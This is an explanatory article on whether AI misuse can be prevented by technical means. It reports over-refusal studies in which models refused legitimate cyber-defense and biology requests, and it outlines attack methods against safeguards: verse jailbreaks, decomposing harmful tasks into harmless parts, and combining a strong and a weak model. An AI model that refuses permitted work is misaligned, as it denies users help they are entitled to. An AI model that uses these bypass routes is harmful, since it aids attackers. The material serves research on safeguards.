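# Can AI misuse be prevented completely by technical means?

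## What a complete solution to AI misuse would have to do

AI misuse is a person's deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. The systems are mostly general-purpose models, such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, which learn from enormous collections of text and images and can then write, program, explain and, increasingly, carry out tasks on a computer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that over 100 experts helped to prepare, finds that people already use such systems for scams, fraud, blackmail and fake sexual images of real people. Weapons are a graver worry, and in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because, after their own tests, they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon.

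A safeguard here means any technical measure meant to prevent misuse. The leading companies all build safeguards into their products, and people keep finding ways around them. It is disputed whether this will always be true, and the dispute is hard to follow without knowing what a safeguard would have to do to leave no way around it.

### What counts as misuse

Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, define misuse as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes", which excludes accidents and incompetent use. They concede that misuse is a political concept because people disagree about what is harmful, so they keep to cases that large parts of society would recognise as harmful.

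Misuse is one of several dangers from AI, and the others call for different remedies. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper on very capable future systems, sorts the dangers by who, if anyone, has bad intent. In misuse, it is the user. In what the paper calls misalignment, it is the model, which knowingly does something its developer did not want. In a mistake, it is nobody, as when a model that runs a power grid overloads a line because it does not know the line needs maintenance. Ordinary testing prevents many mistakes, but it works less well against misuse because a malicious user looks for the cases the engineers forgot.

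Misuse also differs from an attack on the model's user. In a prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in a web page or document that the model reads while working for a user, and the user is the victim if the model follows them. Developers treat the two problems separately. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of the controls that AI providers document, lists one set of Anthropic classifiers that can block harmful output sought by a malicious user, and another that checks screenshots for injected instructions when a model operates a computer. Usage of the terms varies, though. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, use "prompt injection" for inputs that get a model past its own safeguards, which most people would call jailbreaking.

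### Where a safeguard can act

Developers can start preventing misuse before they train a model, by removing material from the training data so that the model never learns what an attacker would want to know. For example, OpenAI removed violent and sexual images from the training data for its image generator DALL-E 2. Filtering seems to work better for a broad field of knowledge than for a particular behaviour. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter), suggests why. It found filtering useful for keeping out knowledge related to biological threats, but found signs of a basic limit where the unwanted behaviour, such as rudeness, requires no precise information.

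Next, the developer can train the model to refuse. The usual method, according to a spring 2026 article in The Indian Express, is to show the model thousands of requests it should not answer, so that it learns to recognise similar ones. In adversarial training, developers also invent their own attacks and train the model to withstand them. They need an example of a failure before they can train against it, so they are always responding to earlier attacks. Some researchers try instead to make a trained model forget dangerous material ("unlearning"). Shah and colleagues call this ideal but say that they have so far been unable to achieve it technically, and that it may damage too many beneficial uses to be practical.

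A filter is a program, separate from the main model, that inspects the user's prompt, the model's answer or both, and blocks some of them. A filter trained on examples is also called a classifier. The Anthropic classifiers in *Beyond Training* run on the company's servers, out of the user's reach, and can stop an answer while it is streaming. Filters use extra computing power, and they too fail to catch some misuse.

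These methods judge one exchange at a time, but a provider can also look at what an account has done over weeks. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, consider this a much easier technical problem, since hundreds of queries give an analyst far more to go on than a single prompt, and an attack that has already happened can serve as evidence of intent. Anthropic used such monitoring to discover that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used Claude to target roughly 30 companies and government agencies. However, Claude had already helped the hackers before anyone noticed them, which shows the weakness of this method.

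Providers can decide who gets to use a model. They can check identities, keep known offenders out, or open a model only to vetted groups. In 2026 Anthropic limited its model Claude Mythos to a small number of organisations because it found security holes in software so quickly. These limits work only while the developer controls the model, which is why Shah and colleagues give protection against theft the same weight as the other measures. Once the parameters are public, users can run the model themselves and remove its safeguards. Anderljung and Hazell note that users could switch off the safety filter in early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion by deleting a few lines of code.

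The last place to stop misuse is outside the AI system, where somebody uses the output. An email scanner can block a fraudulent message whether a person or a model wrote it. DNA synthesis companies can screen orders for dangerous sequences, and software firms can patch a vulnerability before an attacker exploits it. According to a 2026 review by Bengio and colleagues, there is still little evidence on how well such measures work against AI-assisted attacks in particular.

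Developers combine several of these safeguards, a strategy called defence in depth. Bengio and colleagues' 2025 update illustrates it with the usual picture, a row of Swiss cheese slices. Every slice has holes, and harm gets through only where the holes line up.

### Jailbreaks and the two kinds of error

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets it to give help its safeguards should have blocked. Suppose a school's tutoring model may offer hints but never finished homework. A pupil asks for a short play in which a teacher reads the answers aloud, and the model writes it. This jailbreak is narrow if it works only for that worksheet. If the pupil finds an opening paragraph that gets the model to produce finished homework in every subject, that is a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unblocks a whole class of forbidden tasks. Universal jailbreaks matter more for serious misuse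 because an attacker with a long project needs many answers and would otherwise have to find a new trick for each.

People can get past an AI system's protections without technical tricks. The Indian Express reported that researchers in Italy did this with 31 AI systems by writing their requests in verse.

A safeguard can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a harmless request that it blocks. In 2023, for example, DALL-E 2 refused a request for a picture of Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat. A false negative is a harmful request that it lets through. Anderljung and Hazell give the example of a user who wants a violent image, knows that the filter checks for violent words, and asks for a horse lying in a puddle of red liquid. Filters have improved since these examples, but they still make both kinds of error.

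A typical classifier gives each request a score, roughly the probability that it is harmful, and the system blocks requests that score above a threshold the developer chooses. Lowering the threshold lets fewer harmful requests through but blocks more harmless ones. A better classifier can reduce both errors at once, but with any given classifier, the developer can only reduce one by increasing the other.

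### Both halves of "complete"

A complete solution must give no serious help to any attacker and cause no important loss to legitimate users. Anything that makes misuse rarer, less severe or harder without meeting both conditions is a partial solution.

A complete solution would have to stop any attacker, including people with skill, money and months to spare. Developers normally promise less. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests the safeguards of leading models, recommends that developers state which attackers a safeguard is supposed to stop and what they assume about those attackers. A developer might meet a requirement written for amateurs and still be far from a complete solution.

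The word "serious," by contrast, makes the standard easier to meet. A model that repeats what any search engine would return gives an attacker little help. The relevant measure is uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with the AI system than with the other tools available. Not every wrongly refused request is an important loss, either. A user who has to rephrase a question about a hat loses a minute, but the loss is important if a model refuses to discuss infectious disease with medical students or network security with the people who defend networks.

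The definition needs the second condition, about users, because the first is trivial to meet without it. A model that refuses every request, or that its developer has switched off, gives no help to attackers. Nobody would call either a solution, but both would meet a definition that only required a safeguard to stop all misuse.

Anderljung and Hazell turn the exchange between the two conditions into a formula, which they call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. It multiplies two ratios:

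- The Value Ratio is (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use).
- The Targetedness Ratio is (share of misuses caught ÷ share of legitimate uses wrongly caught) × (average effect on the misuses ÷ average effect on the uses).

The product is the harm that a safeguard prevents divided by the value that it destroys, so a result above 1 favours the safeguard. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 requests in a million are harmful, and that a filter catches 99% of them while wrongly blocking 1% of the rest. It stops 99 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones, or 101 harmless requests for each harmful one. The filter is worth using only if the average misuse does more than 101 times as much harm as the average legitimate use does good. That is clearly true of help with a weapon that could kill thousands, but not of offensive limericks. Even where the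 filter is worth using, it is not a complete solution, because it misses one harmful request in every hundred.

Total refusal also fits the formula. It blocks every misuse and every legitimate use, so the Targetedness Ratio is 1 and only the Value Ratio remains, which measures whether the model does more harm than good. A few products do, such as DeepNude, an application that removed the clothes from people in photographs. Anderljung and Hazell cite it and see nothing to regret in a restriction that leaves such a system with no value. General-purpose models are different because so much of what people do with them is worth keeping.

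### Four claims that are easy to confuse

People who say that AI misuse "cannot be prevented" may mean different things, and evidence for one claim is often not evidence for another.

The most modest claim, that no perfect safeguard exists today, is well supported. The AI Security Institute reports in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that its testers found universal jailbreaks in every system they examined. Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2026 that developers still cannot fully prevent models from helping with even well-known and overtly harmful acts.

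A much bolder claim is that no complete solution can exist in principle, meaning that any useful model will give some attacker serious help, however good the engineering becomes. A long record of broken safeguards makes this more believable but cannot prove it, since people also failed to build aeroplanes for a long time before they succeeded. Proving it would take a mathematical proof or an argument about what models and requests are like. Testing cannot prove that a solution is complete either. Shah and colleagues point out that even if a developer's own testers fail to break a safeguard, a determined attacker may put in more effort than they did.

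Another claim is that safeguards could stop all serious misuse, but only by restricting users more than anyone would accept. How much users would lose depends on the task. The security firm LayerX found in 2026 that Claude would attack a computer network if told it was testing the network's defences. Closing that loophole might stop some criminals, but it might also stop companies from testing their own networks. Narayanan and Kapoor write that many developers block all nude images and think the loss worth it, while hardly anyone would defend a model that refused to write emails because some emails are fraudulent.

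Finally, the other claims do not imply that safeguards are useless, though some people conclude this. Spam filters have never been perfect, but Anderljung and Hazell cite an estimate by researchers at Microsoft and Google that people would see 300 times as much spam if companies did not invest in stopping it. The broken safeguards that The Indian Express describes show only that guardrails are imperfect, though it comes close to calling them useless when it writes that on many AI systems they are "more like suggestions than barriers". In *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the UK government reports that every system the institute tested remains open to some form of bypass, but also that the safeguards have improved a great deal. Even Narayanan and Kapoor, who think that no technical fix for misuse exists, say that training models to refuse is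 not useless.

### The positions

One argument against a complete solution is that harmful and harmless uses need the same knowledge, so a model cannot supply it for one and withhold it for the other. Another is that an attacker can combine individually harmless answers into a harmful result. There are also mathematical proofs that no filter catches everything. The opposing demand, for guardrails that nobody can bypass, is central to a dispute over Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.

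Other people think completeness is the wrong goal. Some hold that partial safeguards are enough as long as the harm that slips through stays bounded. Some would control who has access to a model, or remove dangerous knowledge from it, instead of judging requests. Others would put the main defences outside the model, at the points where attackers have to use what it gives them. How far these people really disagree depends on how much harm a single successful attacker can do and how much effort a successful attack takes.

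## The case that harmful and harmless uses need the same knowledge

Scientists faced a version of this problem long before chatbots. Research on how a virus spreads helps people make vaccines, but it may also help someone start an epidemic. Biologists call such work dual-use research. In 2011 the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the wider problem an "information hazard", a risk that comes from spreading true information. In 2020 Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe asked whether publishing AI research helps attackers or defenders more.

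In March 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor argued, in *AI safety is not a model property*, that in most cases a chatbot cannot help the vaccine researcher and refuse the terrorist. Chatbots seem to have this option because they answer people one at a time, whereas a scientific journal makes one decision for all its readers.

### The model does not see what makes a request harmful

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing, in which a criminal emails people to trick them into opening a malicious link or attachment. In their own small tests, they found that language models can write persuasive phishing emails, tailored to a particular person from public information. But the text of such an email may only mention an urgent project deadline and ask the recipient to open a file. Colleagues send each other emails like that every day. The harm is in the attachment, which the criminal has no reason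 to give the model. To guarantee that a model never writes a phishing email, its developer would have to stop it from writing emails at all.

Narayanan and Kapoor see the same pattern in biology. A would-be bioterrorist has to obtain raw materials, grow cultures without killing them or infecting himself, and then spread the result. Most of his questions would be about synthetic biology in general, so a model could be certain of not helping him only if it refused all bioengineering questions. They also thought that the dangerous information was already on the internet and that the laboratory work was the hard part. Developers have since become less confident that models give attackers so little extra help, but the argument about ordinary questions does not depend on this. It becomes stronger as models become better laboratory assistants, because their answers to ordinary questions are then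 more useful to an attacker.

Even a model trained never to produce falsehoods could be used for disinformation. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research which found that true but misleading content on social media contributed 50 times as much to vaccine hesitancy as false content did. A propagandist could ask the model for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context himself.

Nobody in these examples needs a jailbreak. Narayanan and Kapoor think jailbreaks are potentially fixable, but a criminal who asks for an ordinary email has not broken any safeguard that an engineer could repair. Their argument therefore concerns what is possible in principle, not only what the technology could do in 2024.

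The argument also depends on the attacker controlling how much the model sees. If the model knew who was asking, it could help the marketing department and refuse the criminal, even though both want the same email. Some safeguards try to infer the missing context from the conversation, but *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) points out that this context consists entirely of what the user has typed, so an attacker can easily make it up.

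Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions, including sexual abuse material involving children, which is harmful whatever anyone does with it, and copyrighted text that a model has memorised and reproduces. They originally included intimate images of people who had not consented to them, until a reader pointed out that a model cannot determine whether the person in a picture consented. They corrected the essay in a footnote and now call these images an excellent example of their rule, because the only sure way to refuse them is to refuse all intimate imagery. The argument does not imply that blocking is always a mistake, as developers' bans on nude images show, but it does imply that blocking will stop some harmless uses too.

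Cullen O'Keefe, who writes about AI and law on his site *Jural Networks*, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in May 2024 with a post called *AI safety is sometimes a model property*. He agrees with a number of their points, but argues that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model and sometimes on the system or setting around it, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. The disagreement is smaller than the two titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor concede that some refusals belong in the model and O'Keefe does not claim that all of them do. They still disagree about how often the benefits of a model's refusal outweigh its drawbacks.

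### When the text is the same

A little algebra makes that question exact. Suppose that many people send a model the same text, and that a share *p* of them are malicious. A rule that sees only the text has to treat them all alike. Tossing a coin would not help either, since the rule would then block both groups equally often. Let *H* be the average harm from answering a malicious sender and *B* the average benefit from answering a benign one. For each request that it blocks, the rule prevents *p* × *H* of harm and destroys (1 − *p*) × *B* of benefit, on average. Blocking therefore pays only if

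*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *B*.

If 1 in 10,000 people who send a request is malicious and the answer is worth $10 to each of the others, blocking the request is worthwhile only if the expected harm per malicious request exceeds $99,990 (9,999 × $10). Most malicious senders never carry out an attack. If only 1 in 1,000 does, the attack has to cause about $100 million of damage to justify blocking.

When harmful and harmless uses need the same knowledge, the Targetedness Ratio in Anderljung and Hazell's Misuse-Use Tradeoff is 1, as it is under total refusal. *H* counts only uplift, the help a model adds beyond other sources, so it is close to zero for anything a search engine would also supply.

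Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants Claude to behave, recommends much the same reasoning. It suggests imagining that 1,000 users have sent the same message and choosing the best response to all of them. It says that some tasks may be so dangerous that Claude should decline even if only 1 user in 1,000, or 1 in a million, could use them to harm others. Other tasks would be fine even if most of the people asking meant ill, because the possible harm is small or the benefit to everyone else is large. If each harmless answer is worth $10, declining is better when one misuse would do more than $9,990 of harm at 1 in 1,000, or just under $10 million at 1 in a million. The harm from serious help towards a pandemic would exceed both amounts.

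The inequality can therefore justify blocking many requests. But when honest and malicious people send the same text, and the answer matters to both, no rule based only on the text can be a complete solution. It must either give attackers serious help or deny legitimate users something important.

### When requests only look alike

Many harmful requests differ at least a little from harmless ones, and a filter can learn the difference. But when harmful requests are rare, even an accurate filter flags mostly harmless ones, which is known as the base-rate problem. Suppose the filter from the earlier example, which catches 99% of malicious requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, screens 10 million requests, of which 1,000 are malicious. It would flag 990 malicious requests and about 100,000 harmless ones.

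| | Malicious | Benign |
|---|---|---|
| All requests | 1,000 | 9,999,000 |
| Flagged | 990 | 99,990 |
| Let through | 10 | 9,899,010 |

Fewer than 1 in 100 flagged requests are malicious. The developer would have to cut the false positive rate from 1% to about 0.01% for half of the flagged requests to be malicious, and the filter would still miss 10 malicious requests.

The filter is still far better than a rule that cannot tell the requests apart. It blocks 101 benign requests for each malicious one, so if each benign request again brings a $10 benefit, the filter is worth using once a malicious request does more than $1,010 of expected harm. For identical texts, the threshold was $99,990. The threshold is about a hundred times lower here only because the filter can tell requests apart, and an attacker can reduce that advantage by copying the wording of honest users.

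Computer security is a practical example of this overlap, because defenders routinely ask about attacks. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) collected 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams in the United States defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every prompt came from a legitimate defender, yet the models refused 12.2% of them, counting answers that were evasive or too general to be useful. They refused most often where the students most needed help, rejecting 34.3% of requests about analysing malware and 43.8% of requests about hardening a system, which means closing off the ways into it. They refused no requests about reading logs, presumably because that work doesn't sound like an attack.

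Words such as "exploit" and "payload" raised the refusal rate from 11.2% to 30.5%. Models refused 21.8% of prompts from students who explained that they had permission, against 11.6% from students who did not. When Campbell and colleagues removed the explanation from the refused prompts but otherwise kept the tasks the same, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. They suggest that the models had learned to associate such claims with jailbreaks, since attackers also claim to be security researchers. This is only a hypothesis, but it fits well with the context argument that a user's claim to be a defender is poor evidence because anyone can make it.

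The study does not show that errors on this scale are unavoidable. It tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, all from 2024, and their refusal rates ranged from 19.5% for Claude to 6.6% for Llama. If a model refuses a task in one wording and performs it in another, at least one of the two responses was a mistake, and better training could correct it.

Evidence from biology is similar. *Evaluating calibrated refusal* (2026), which introduces a test of AI agents in biotechnology research, reports that harmless work was refused about as often as concealed hazards, or more often. Most refusals came from the providers' filters, which acted before the model began to reason about the task. Models with room to reason showed signs of spotting more of the real threats. So some of today's false positives come from judging requests too quickly, and only the rest arise because harmful and harmless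 uses need the same knowledge.

### An answer that helps only the defender

Besides answering or refusing, a sufficiently clever model might find an answer that is useful to honest people and useless to attackers. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, tested this idea informally before turning to mathematics. They asked Claude Opus 5.5 for ways to make a coworker unhappy, and it declined. They then told it that a coworker might be planning to do this to them, and it listed tactics with examples, which would help a bully as much as a victim. Finally, they asked for a reply that would help only a sincere person. Claude answered that this was impossible but that one could get close, and it suggested keeping brief notes and talking to a trusted colleague or manager. It is unclear whether such a reply is less helpful than it could be or still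 contains something a bully could exploit.

To find out whether the trade-off is fundamental, Mattsson and colleagues describe a zero-sum game between a defender and an attacker, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Both players know the payoffs, but the game is too large for them to work out their best strategies. An AI can compute these strategies, and both players hear its advice. The public advice represents a model that cannot distinguish defenders from attackers.

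Advice for one player can help the other. Suppose a guard can watch one of two warehouses, which hold goods worth $1 million and $3 million. A burglar raids one of them and gets everything in it, or nothing if the guard is there. The guard's best plan is to watch the richer warehouse three nights in four, chosen at random, because the burglar then expects $750,000 wherever he goes. The burglar's best plan is to raid the poorer warehouse three times in four, so that the guard does equally well in either place. A burglar who hears the guard's plan learns that both warehouses are worth raiding, and only has to solve a simple equation to find how often to raid each.

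With two warehouses, anyone could work out the best plan unaided. With thousands of sites and patrols, the hard part is finding which ones belong in the best plan, and the defender's plan reveals that. Mattsson and colleagues prove this for almost all zero-sum games. Finding the attacker's best strategy without the defender's is "P-hard", which puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve in a reasonable number of steps. For someone who already has the defender's strategy, the problem reduces to solving a system of linear equations, which is in an easier class of problems called DET.

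Their main theorem assumes that the attacker can solve every problem that the defender can, as well as every problem in DET. Under that assumption, three conditions cannot all hold:

- Maximal helpfulness: in every game, the advice is enough for the defender to compute her best strategy.
- Non-maximal harmfulness: in at least one game, the advice is not enough for the attacker to compute his.
- No situational awareness: both players receive the same advice and everything they need to interpret it.

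The proof assumes that the advice always gives the defender her best strategy. The attacker receives the same advice and computes at least as well as she does, so he can work out her strategy and, from it, his own. This holds in every game, so the advice always helps him too.

Any two of the conditions are compatible, since the AI could advise only the defender, everybody, or nobody. This assumes that some games are too hard for an attacker without advice, which computer scientists believe but have not proved. If the assumption were false, the attacker would not need the AI.

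The theorem is a real result, but it is far removed from the everyday problem. It concerns zero-sum games, and a medical student who learns about infectious disease does not gain at a terrorist's expense. Mattsson and colleagues do not think that most interactions are zero-sum. They chose such games because "helpful" and "harmful" have precise meanings there. The theorem also concerns an adviser that is *maximally* helpful in every game, which leaves open whether one that held back a little could avoid most of the harm. A complete solution, as defined earlier, does not require maximal helpfulness, only that legitimate users lose nothing important.

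Their other results show that the answer depends on what there is to know. In one game, two players look for a treasure hidden in one of two places, and they share it if both choose the right one. Without advice, each expects half the treasure. If one player, the defender, alone knew the place, she would expect three quarters. But if the AI announces the place publicly, both players go there and she expects only half again, so public advice cannot help her.

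In another game there are four equally likely situations. In two of them, knowing the situation helps only the defender, and in the other two it helps only the attacker. An AI that reveals everything leaves the defender's expected payoff unchanged at one half. If it reveals only the two situations that help her, her payoff rises to three quarters, and the attacker learns nothing he can use. The suggestion to keep notes about a hostile coworker resembles this kind of advice, since it helps the target more than the bully. A detailed explanation of how a piece of malware works is closer to the treasure example.

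Selective silence can also backfire, at least in games that are not zero-sum. Suppose an AI can truthfully announce that a defender is strong, which discourages attackers. Whenever it stays silent, attackers conclude that the defender is weak and attack in force. In Mattsson and colleagues' example, the defender's expected payoff falls from 2 without the AI to −3.5 with it.

The last condition looks easiest to give up. A developer could vet its users, or a model could ask the supposed victim what has happened so far and how it felt. Mattsson and colleagues note that an attacker can invent such experiences, or behave well for several rounds to get valuable advice later. Extra context helps to the extent that the AI can verify it or that it is hard to fake.

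### What people want from an ambiguous request

When a request's wording does not reveal its intent, someone has to choose between refusing, which might turn away an honest user, and answering, which might help a malicious one. Xu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent*, asked 95 people to make that choice and told them about both risks. They wrote seven requests that could come from either kind of user, such as a request for common gaslighting tactics from someone who suspects that another person is manipulating them.

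About half of the respondents were inclined to answer the gaslighting question, and 12.6% to refuse it. The results for questions about scams and identity theft were similar. Most respondents favoured refusing a worried parent who wanted a list of pornographic websites to block (72.6%) and someone who asked how a person in the news had made a bomb in a school laboratory (66.3%). On a question about how hackers had broken into a website, the largest group, 42.1%, was neutral or unsure. These results fit the blocking threshold, in that people seem to accept more lost benefit when they find the possible result more alarming, but 95 answers to an online survey do not settle what a developer should do.

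In the rest of the study, Xu and colleagues tried existing jailbreaks against a language model acting as a filter. Requests with obvious signs of an attack rarely got through, while requests that resembled normal questions often did. The researchers then developed a way to make harmful requests look more ordinary, and on one set of test questions, about nine in ten of these requests passed the filter. This doesn't establish that a filter is helpless against harmful requests that sound ordinary, though it may seem to.

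But when the researchers told the filter what to look for, it blocked most of these requests. With OpenAI's o4-mini as the filter, only 8% to 10% of requests in one version of the attack passed on two of the test sets. A disguised request still differs in wording from an honest one, so a filter can learn to recognise it. The researchers did not measure how many harmless requests the better-informed filter would have blocked, so they warn that their results do not establish an unavoidable trade-off for filters that read only the request. They add that even if two people send the same text with different intentions, there may be a reply that is safe and useful for both, such as an explanation without the actionable details.

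### A blurred line with clear cases on both sides

Not all cases are hard. *Claude's Constitution* contrasts two messages on the same subject. One asks which common household chemicals produce a dangerous gas when combined, and Anthropic thinks it is probably fine for Claude to say which ones to keep apart and why. The other asks for detailed instructions for making dangerous gases at home, which Claude should be more hesitant to give. The knowledge overlaps, but people who want to avoid an accident have little use for the instructions. In the inequality, the second wording raises *p* and lowers the benefit lost by refusing.

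Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, develop this idea for computer security, where a ban on whole topics would shut out the defenders. They start from the same premise as Narayanan and Kapoor, that nobody can reliably deduce a user's intention from a request. Their conclusion is that a developer should ignore the stated purpose and grade what the request would actually accomplish. Working with security practitioners, they settled on five properties:

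- how much of an attack the model would carry out by complying
- how much harm that attack could do
- how much expertise the response would supply
- how much the response could improve someone's security
- how often legitimate users ask for such a thing.

The first three properties together give an estimate of *H*, and the fourth corresponds roughly to *B*. The last is weak evidence about *p*, because malicious requests tend to be unusual, but many honest ones are too.

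In one example, a single task moves from harmless to harmful in steps. A user asks a model to check a private codebase for syntax errors, which contributes nothing to an attack. Asking it to look for common security vulnerabilities contributes a little. If the model also writes a program to exploit each vulnerability, it does a meaningful part of an attacker's work. If it then finds vulnerable targets on the internet and runs the program against them, it does nearly all of it. The two ends of this sequence are easy to judge, but the middle is hard because companies do commission exploits to test their own systems. It is also easy to judge a request to change a hospital's backup power system so that emergency power comes on late unless the user still has an active staff account.

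Grading by content also removes an inconsistency. Linder and colleagues gave three leading models a request to collect stored passwords and then erase the logs. All three refused with one introduction and complied with another, although the actions were identical. Under the framework, the introduction does not count, so stating a purpose helps neither an attacker who lies nor an honest defender who tells the truth. The defender's only remedy is to prove who she is by some other means.

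The framework leaves the developer to decide which requests to allow. A strict policy might allow only requests with low offensive risk and at least a moderate defensive benefit, and a lenient one would accept more requests with intermediate grades. The grading also requires judgement. The experts sometimes disagreed about how much skill a task required, and their estimates of how often legitimate users make a request depended heavily on where they had worked. Linder and colleagues graded their examples by hand and have not shown that a program could do it reliably.

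Harmful and harmless uses do not *always* need the same knowledge, because a developer can refuse the most harmful requests while losing almost nothing of value. This is a good reason to build safeguards, but attackers can also use less harmful requests. Linder and colleagues acknowledge that their framework grades each request alone, and they cite the Chinese hackers' use of Claude as proof that many requests can add up to a serious attack even when each contributes little.

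## The case that harmful tasks can be built from harmless answers

A safeguard could judge every answer correctly and still fail, because the harm may lie in the combination. In Isaac Asimov's robot stories, robots may not injure a human being, but several of them can together poison someone if each performs a step that seems innocent. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) mention this loophole in a footnote and argue that language models have it too. Splitting a harmful task into parts that each look harmless is now usually called decomposition.

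### The composition argument

Ransomware encrypts a victim's files and keeps them locked until the victim pays. Glukhov and colleagues point out that the individual functions in such a program can be ordinary code. An attacker could ask for each function in a separate conversation, and a correctly working filter would allow every answer. The attacker would then combine the functions himself, without needing a jailbreak.

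The argument holds only if each part is permissible on its own, the attacker knows how the parts fit together and what to ask to get them, and the safeguard cannot connect the requests.

Glukhov and colleagues admit that these assumptions can fail, and give the alphabet as an example. Every forbidden text consists of letters, and any useful model must be able to print letters. But someone who can put the letters in the right order already knows the text, so the model has taught them nothing. An attacker gains only if the pieces contain something the attacker couldn't have supplied, and Glukhov and colleagues think this has to be judged case by case.

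A developer could close the loophole by approving a fixed list of prompts and answers and checking every combination in advance, but the number of combinations would be immense and the model would be little more than a lookup table. That would fail the half of the definition that protects legitimate users. Glukhov and colleagues also argue mathematically that filters cannot always recognise harmful content. They conclude that developers should treat misuse as a computer security problem, with tools such as access controls and user monitoring.

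### Combining a strong model with a weak one

An attacker with more than one model doesn't need every part of the task to be harmless. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) observe that many harmful tasks consist of a hard but harmless part and an easy but harmful part. A leading model will do the hard part, and a weaker model that rarely refuses can do the rest.

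In one experiment, Jones and colleagues wrote 100 programming problems with a model's help and paired each with three security flaws. The goal was a working program that contained a particular flaw, of the kind an attacker might slip into shared software. Claude 3 Opus nearly always refused. Llama 2 70B, an open-weight model, usually tried but wasn't good enough. Neither succeeded more than about 3% of the time alone, but together they succeeded 43% of the time. When the task was split into two steps and one model did both, the success rate stayed at about 3% or below, so the gain came from combining the models and not merely from splitting the task.

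The gain was not always so large. Mixtral 8x7B, another open-weight model, reached 25% alone and 31% with help from Opus. GPT-4 did the grading, and all of these models are now old. But better refusal training would not fix the problem the experiment shows, because Opus was answering a harmless request for a secure program.

Jones and colleagues add that the result matters only if the attacker is "bounded", meaning that he could not simply do the work himself. An attacker is bounded when he wants to automate an attack and run it many times, or when the task is beyond human ability.

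### Measuring what harmless answers give away

If harmless answers can add up to a harmful one, it would help to know how fast. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, propose a measure. They imagine an attacker who wants the answer to a forbidden question, and they ask how much more confident he is in the right answer after talking to the model. If his confidence was *p* before and is *q* afterwards, the leakage is

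*q* × log(*q* ÷ *p*).

Base-2 logarithms give the leakage in bits. Suppose the attacker starts with 32 equally likely candidates and ends up certain of the right one. Then *p* is 1/32, *q* is 1, and the leakage is log₂(32), or 5 bits. Five well-chosen yes-or-no answers could provide this much, since each could halve the list.

The formula multiplies by *q* because a chance that grows but stays small is less dangerous than a large one. An attacker who goes from 10% to 90% confidence and one who goes from 0.1% to 0.9% have both multiplied their confidence by nine, but the second still has almost no idea of the answer. The formula gives about 2.9 bits for the first and 0.03 for the second.

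Suppose a safeguard guarantees that no answer reveals more than 0.1 bits on average, whatever the attacker already knows. If leaks add up, 50 answers can still reveal as much as 5 bits, which is enough to single out one of the 32 candidates.

The developer is better off when the leaks from separate answers only add up. Glukhov and colleagues prove that the total leakage is at most the number of answers times the limit per answer, plus a term for how the answers depend on each other. The extra term is needed because two answers can be useless separately but decisive together. For example, one note could contain a random number, and another could contain a safe's combination with that number added to it. Neither note alone opens the safe, but anyone with both can subtract the first number from the second to get the combination.

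A developer who wants to keep the total low must therefore set a very low limit per answer, which makes the model much less useful to honest users. Glukhov and colleagues describe a simple safeguard that returns the model's real answer with a certain probability and a blank otherwise. If the most revealing answer would leak 1 bit and the limit is 0.1 bits, the safeguard can give the real answer only one time in ten. Keeping 50 answers below 1 bit in total, even without the extra term, would require a limit of 0.02 bits, and users would get a real answer one time in fifty. The safeguard does not distinguish honest users from attackers, so honest users lose 90% of the model's value under the first limit and 98% under the second.

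Nobody would sell such a product, and a cleverer safeguard could be more selective. But Glukhov and colleagues also prove a limit for every safeguard that keeps to the leakage bound, which quantifies the earlier problem of shared knowledge. An honest user can learn no more than the bound plus an allowance for how far the user's question differs from the attacker's and for what the answer teaches about permissible things. Someone with a question about tax law may therefore lose little from a bound on leaks about pathogens, but a vaccine researcher whose question is nearly the same as the attacker's can learn hardly more than the attacker is allowed to.

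The theorem would be difficult to use in practice because a developer would have to know how much each possible answer reveals to each possible attacker. The measure works better in experiments. Glukhov and colleagues had small models question a larger model behind a filter about multiple-choice problems in dangerous biology and chemistry. Decomposition leaked 1.5 to 2.4 times as much information as a standard jailbreaking method, although one of the four comparisons was not statistically significant. It also set off the filter less often.

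### Does dividing the task take an expert?

Someone who knows exactly which 20 questions to ask about a weapon already knows a good deal about the subject. If dividing the task takes most of the skill that the model was supposed to supply, this method mainly helps people who could do most of the work without the model.

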